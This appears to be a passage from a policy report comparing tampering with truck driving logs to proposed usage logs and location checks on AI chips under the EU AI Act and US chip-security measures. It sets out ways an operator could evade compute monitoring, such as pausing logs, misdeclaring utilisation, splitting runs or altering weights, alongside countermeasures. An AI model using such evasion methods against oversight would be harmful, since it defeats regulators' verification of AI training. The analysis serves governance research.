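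The group of cited carriers was probably small, because inspectors found only 146 out-of-service violations for tampering in all of North America during Roadcheck. Those carriers may also have been unusually careless, since CVSA had announced months earlier that inspectors would look for tampering.

Tampering may still cause crashes, since it lets tired drivers keep driving. Researchers could test this better by following the same carriers over time and checking whether their crash rates rose when they began to falsify logs. Even without such a test, inspectors can treat a tampering citation as a warning sign and check the carrier's other trucks.

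### How false logs distort the figures

CVSA's Jeremy Disbrow told Transport Topics that tampering often goes undetected. Violation rates are therefore unreliable, because inspectors record no violation when a forged log deceives them. Paper logs had the same problem, so a comparison of rates before and after the mandate depends on whether drivers and carriers hid violations more or less often once it took effect.

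A made-up example shows how far recorded violations can differ from real ones. Suppose inspectors check 100 drivers under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Drivers over the limit | Violations hidden | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper logs | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| ELDs that are hard to falsify | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| ELDs that vendors rewrite | 20 | 18 | 2 |

When ELDs are hard to falsify, illegal driving falls by half, but recorded violations rise from five to six. If vendors rewrite the ELD records instead, recorded violations fall by 60%, although drivers break the limits as often as before. A falling violation rate is therefore a sign of better compliance only if falsification has not become more successful.

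The 2018 fall in recorded violations was probably real. If ELDs made it harder to hide violations, as FMCSA and the researchers believe, the true improvement could have been larger than the recorded one. Later figures are harder to interpret because some vendors now rewrite logs so well that inspectors need outside evidence to detect the changes. An increase in citations for false logs is just as ambiguous, since it can result from more fraud or better-trained inspectors.

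False logs affect crash totals much less, because police record crashes regardless of what is in the log. But they can hide the cause of a crash, since an investigator who sees ten hours of rest in a falsified log may conclude that the driver was not tired. Counting only fatigue-related crashes, as some critics proposed, would therefore make the result depend partly on how honestly drivers recorded their hours.

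False logs also distort comparisons between groups. Drivers who exceed the limits and hide it with a rewritten log still count as ELD users, which makes honest use of the device look less effective. In the CVSA study, the comparison group includes carriers whose tampering nobody noticed. If they also crash more often, the true difference between honest and dishonest carriers is larger than 55.7%.

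### Why the European evidence is weaker

Europe has required tachographs since 1970, so researchers have no recent "before" period for trucks and no comparable group that never had to carry one. The move to digital tachographs in 2006 offers little help because it applied only to new vehicles. Comparing digital with analogue trucks would also mean comparing new trucks with old ones, which have older brakes and other safety equipment.

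According to FMCSA's 2014 review, the European Commission could not measure the benefits of digital recorders in their early years because too few trucks had them. The Commission expected compliance to improve gradually as the devices spread. The review suggested that differences in enforcement between countries also made the effect hard to measure.

The Commission's offence statistics do not show whether the mandates reduced violations. Total offences rose by 35% between 2019–20 and 2021–22, but member states also checked many more companies, and the pandemic disrupted traffic in the first period. The rise could therefore reflect better detection, more traffic or more illegal driving.

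The extension to vans in July 2026 is a better opportunity because researchers could compare changes in crashes between vans in international work and similar vans that stay in their home country and remain exempt. But the driving limits began applying to the international vans on the same day as the recorder requirement, so the comparison would measure their combined effect.

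## What would carry over to usage logs on AI chips?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The regulator mostly learns the operation count from the developer, much as inspectors once learned a driver's hours from a paper log. Some researchers therefore want AI chips to keep usage logs that outsiders can check.

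Chips are convenient to monitor because training an advanced model takes so many of them. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* argues that the most dangerous models are also the easiest to regulate, since their developers need expensive data centres the size of football fields. An article in Lawfare says that firmware, the software built into a chip, could let regulators verify what developers use their chips for. Governments might use usage logs to enforce their own laws or to check rival states' compliance with a treaty.

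### What a chip could record

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | How long the chip was busy | How fast it worked, and on what |
| Amount of computation | How many operations it performed | Which model they were for |
| Location | Roughly where the chip is | Everything about its use |
| Fingerprints of a model | Which version of a model the chip held at a given moment | What the model is for |

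The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed the fingerprints in 2023. The chip would periodically store a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, but it would prevent the developer from later passing off a different model as the one it had trained. An inspector would ask for the training records, repeat a small part of the run and check that it led to the same hash.

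In 2024 the think tanks RAND and CNAS (in "Secure, Governable Chips") considered chips that could also enforce limits, for example by needing a renewable licence to keep working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips issue certificates for their workloads, each tied to the chip-hours the workload took. A verifier who knows how many chips an operator has, and that they ran almost continuously, can work out roughly how many chip-hours the certificates should cover. If they cover too few, the operator has withheld some certificates, just as a gap between two odometer readings reveals unrecorded driving.

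### A training run just over the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but averages 40% of that speed because it often waits for data.

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

This run is 4% over the EU threshold. If the log omitted a tenth of the hours, the total would fall to 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is 7% under. The operator could omit that much by stopping the logging on every chip for three days, or on 1,000 of the chips for the whole month. Stopping it on every chip for 26 hours would be enough to get below the threshold.

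A log of operating time alone would be even easier to exploit. It would show 7.2 million chip-hours, and an inspector would have to multiply that by the chips' average speed. If the operator declared 38% of peak speed instead of 40%, the result would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The logged hours would still be accurate, as the pulses are in a tachograph with a false calibration.

Counting operations directly avoids this problem, but chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who ignored the repeated calculations would accuse an honest operator. Allowing for them would let a dishonest operator hide a run half the size of the declared one.

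The same paper describes "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its declared work leaves too little capacity for a forbidden run. In the example, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, so the unused 60% is larger than the threshold. Chip-hours are a tighter measure, since a chip that spends an hour on one job can do little other work in that hour.

### Location checks have come first

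The measures closest to wide use in December 2026 record where chips are. The best known is the Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025 that is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add it to the annual defence bill and give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be a periodic on-site audit, a trusted American company's statement that it can account for all its chips, or a location test over the internet. None of these would record what a chip had computed. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or, for location checks, any physical change to the chip. It also does not cover chips inside the United States.

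The Chip Security Act had cleared its House committee in March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the sponsors needed no other lawmaker's approval to attach them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. It is not yet law, however, and the final text may differ from the June version.

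*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that from 30 November, the policy of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is to require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free monitoring software. Neoclouds buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays. The software also monitors how the chips are running, so it could become the basis of a usage log, but Nvidia requires it for identity and location.

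Signal delay is evidence of a chip's location because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the server that sent the request. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but would have to extract its key or place an accomplice near the server to make it seem closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two data centres in the same city.

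A US rule in force since 19 November comes closer to regulating use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of processing performance. US export rules normally score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. If the new rule does the same, a chip like those in the example scores 16,000 at 16 bits, and 750 of them would reach the threshold. At 40% use, those 750 chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

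The rule requires data centres to investigate their customers and does not depend on a log in the chip. A Chinese company that used a foreign subsidiary to hide its identity might pass a poor investigation, just as a carrier can open an account for a driver who does not exist.

### Usage logs are still designs

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of them. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a small supervisory processor that would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers. The processor could count operations, or prove, without revealing the model, that a run had stayed within an agreed limit. The second part, *Technical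 Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers both new chips and retrofits.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described flexHEGs as conceptual in June 2025, and no chipmaker appears to sell one as of December 2026. The certificate scheme is still a proposal. No pending US bill on chip security seems to require a record of computation.

A more recent working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system meant to avoid the wait for new chips. The system could in principle use off-the-shelf components attached to existing hardware. Guards and inspectors would make sure the wiring was correct, and confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

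Writers on AI verification look to nuclear inspections more often than to road transport. Nobody appears to have compared their proposals with truck recorders, so the inferences below are new and no chip project has tested them.

### What a counter would miss

A magnet can stop a tachograph's sensor from detecting the gearbox's motion because the sensor and the gearbox are separate parts. A counter on the same piece of silicon as an AI chip's arithmetic units would be much harder to isolate from what it measures. A counter in the server's software would be easier to tamper with, because the owner controls the server.

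Even a perfect counter would not show which model the operations were for. A developer could split the example run between two cloud accounts, each with about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Both logs would be accurate and below the threshold, like the logs of a driver and an invented co-driver. Fingerprints of the weights would link the two halves if the second account started with exactly the weights the first finished with. But even a small change to the weights produces a completely different hash, so the developer could alter them slightly between the halves. An inspector would then have to examine the models themselves.

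An operator could also label a training job as something else, much as a driver can record unloading as rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that monitoring software cannot simply assume that the data entering a cluster during training is training data, or that the output is the trained model.

For chips, the electricity meter could serve as a second source of evidence, as the satellite receiver does for the tachograph. Suppose each chip uses one kilowatt, including its cooling. The hidden tenth of the example run, 720,000 chip-hours, would consume 720 megawatt-hours. Idle chips also draw some power, so the discrepancy between the logs and the meter would be smaller. A utility's records could still show that supposedly idle chips were working, but not what they were working on.

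### Keys, copies and tests

Chip designers can avoid the tachograph's reliance on shared secrets by giving every chip its own key. An attacker who opened one chip could then forge only that chip's log, and would have to open 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in the example to forge a tenth of the logs.

Deciding who should certify the keys is harder. If Nvidia does it, a regulator has to trust the company that sells the chips, as FMCSA trusts ELD vendors. A foreign government may trust neither Nvidia nor the US government. Europe's common root authority works for tachographs because the countries it serves have little reason to sabotage each other's trucks. Two rival AI powers would probably each want their own key and accept a log only if it was signed with both keys.

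The most useful lesson from ELDs is to send a copy of the log to someone other than the operator early. Vendors can rewrite old driving logs because often nobody else has the original. A chip could send an outside body a hash of its log every hour. At 32 bytes per hash, the 10,000 chips would send only about 230 megabytes in 30 days. The operator could keep the log private until an inspection but could not change it without being detected.

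An operator might block these messages and blame the network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes the idea of "offline licensing" from the 2024 RAND work: a chip would lose some of its functions if it did not receive a confirmation in time. That would make blocking pointless, but a network failure or a hostile regulator could then disable a data centre.

Testing chips before sale should be easier than testing ELDs, because a few companies design most advanced AI chips, while FMCSA's list had almost a thousand devices. A $5 million independent evaluation would add $10 to the price of each chip if the designer sold 500,000 of that model. Huizenga's text doesn't require a laboratory to test a mechanism before use. Starting two years after the law takes effect, however, the Commerce Department would have to study how easily people could tamper with possible improvements and what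 large-scale tampering would cost. The cost matters because someone who can open one chip in a laboratory isn't a threat if they can't afford to open a thousand.

Testing cannot yet give much assurance against the strongest attackers. A laboratory can test whether a tachograph's motion sensor resists a skilled criminal, but a government that wants to hide a training run may have specialised equipment, its own experts and months to spend on each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such well-resourced actors as an open challenge. A realistic aim may be to make tampering leave marks that an inspector can find, as the seals on a tachograph do.

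### Chips that owners already have

The stock of AI chips changes much faster than Europe's truck fleet, which takes about 15 years to turn over. If the number of AI chips in use doubled every year, those sold before a logging rule took effect would make up half of the stock after one year and an eighth after three, even if owners kept them all. Regulators could therefore start by requiring logging only on new chips, but large unlogged clusters would remain for a few years.

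Software can reach chips already in use sooner. But the Chinese technology site 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said whether its requirement covers equipment customers already have, or when it will start. Huizenga's text applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip that stays in place with the same owner.

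Any exemption for older chips would also make them more valuable to people who want to avoid the log, as the ELD exemption does for pre-2000 truck engines. A developer could build a new cluster from used chips that predate the rule. Ending the exemption on a fixed date would limit this.

### Inspection without a road

Truck inspectors can stop a vehicle on a public road without asking the carrier first. A data centre is private property, often in another country, and an inspector needs a law or treaty to get in. Its chips have no equivalent of the weigh station that every truck has to pass.

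Once inside, though, an inspector of chips has an advantage, because one owner keeps thousands of them in the same place. If someone tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 chips, a random check of 30 would find at least one altered chip 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), provided the tampering was visible.

The sample is useful only if the inspector has a full list of the chips. An undeclared data centre would be missing from every sample. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China. Location checks are therefore a sensible first step towards usage logs, even though they don't record how the chips are used.

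Unannounced inspections matter as well. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections and does not require random ones, so an operator could remove the evidence beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Huizenga's June text also uses the word "periodic". CVSA's Roadcheck has the same weakness because it is announced in advance. Ten thousand chips are harder to move than one truck, but an operator could restore the chips' original software overnight.

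### Who would pay for a faulty log

When FMCSA revokes an ELD, the carrier pays for another, at perhaps $250 per truck. If a regulator found that a chip's built-in log was insecure and ordered owners to replace the hardware, replacing 10,000 chips would cost $300 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Owners would know that a regulator would hesitate to give such an order.

It would be better to make the logging part replaceable without discarding the chip, or to make the designer liable for faults. Otherwise, if a chip company saved money on security, its customers would bear the loss, as customers of ELD vendors do. Some ELD vendors return under a new name. A chip designer with billions in sales could hardly do that, but a small company selling monitoring software could.

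Grace periods would be riskier for AI chips than for trucks. In the 60 days that carriers get to replace a revoked ELD, the cluster in the example could complete two unlogged runs above the EU threshold. Huizenga's text likewise requires the Commerce Department to allow "reasonable time" to repair a mechanism before a failure becomes reportable. During repairs, inspectors might have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off.

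### Where trucks are a poor guide

An hour of driving is easy to define, and driving limits apply to every driver in the same way. A limit on training computation is harder to define, because the law has to decide whether to count repeated calculations, later training of the same model, or operations that produce data for another model. A threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If new methods halved the computation needed for a given ability, the example run could produce an equally capable model with 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and an accurate log would show nothing reportable.

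Some rules depend on purpose, which is even harder to log. The November export rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A counter could not distinguish recommending videos from training a language model. An inspector would need to see code or data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A truck's log, by comparison, contains little that a competitor would steal.

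A single missed violation may also matter more with AI chips than with trucks. Truck inspectors miss many false logs, but the system can still do some good by making fraud less profitable on average. If the aim is to prevent one dangerous training run, a one-in-ten chance of detection is not enough. A fine afterwards would not undo the run, and governments that own chips might not fear fines.

Evidence from insiders may carry over better. Former drivers helped expose the alleged log-editing at Extra Mile, and a large training run also needs engineers who know what they are working on. A logging rule could protect engineers who report false records, and this would add little burden.

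### The case against requiring logs

The first objection is that a log gives attackers a new way into the chip. A flaw in it could expose a company's models to thieves or let an enemy interfere with its data centres. The poor security of some ELDs makes this objection more credible. Designers could respond by keeping the log simple, giving it no power to control the chip, and having it tested independently. This would address much of the worry about a counter, but less of the worry about offline licensing, which works by controlling the chip.

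In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Less than three weeks later, the company announced its own requirement for location checks. The argument that these checks are infeasible is now weak. The same objection to usage logs is much stronger, because nobody has shown a usage log working securely on a large cluster whose owner wants to cheat.

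Customers may also fear that the purposes of monitoring will expand, as the tachograph's did. Nvidia similarly introduced software in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance, then made it part of export compliance a year later. A law could limit who may use the log and for what. But the limits on ELD data bind officials more than companies, and a chip designer would gain valuable commercial information if it learned how its customers' workloads were growing.

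The hardest objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. A truck has to follow the rules of the roads it uses, whoever built it, but a data centre can buy unlogged chips from another country and sell its services over the internet. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that verification could increase sales. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* quotes the bill's argument that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. This is plausible for location checks, because a buyer in Malaysia gains from proving that its chips have not gone to China. A buyer gains less from revealing how much it computes, unless the log is a condition for getting the best chips.

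Such a condition works only while the logged chips are clearly better or the alternatives are scarce. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The department would have to give Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. If a usage-log law had the same clause, the department would be most likely to waive its requirements when unlogged chips became common.
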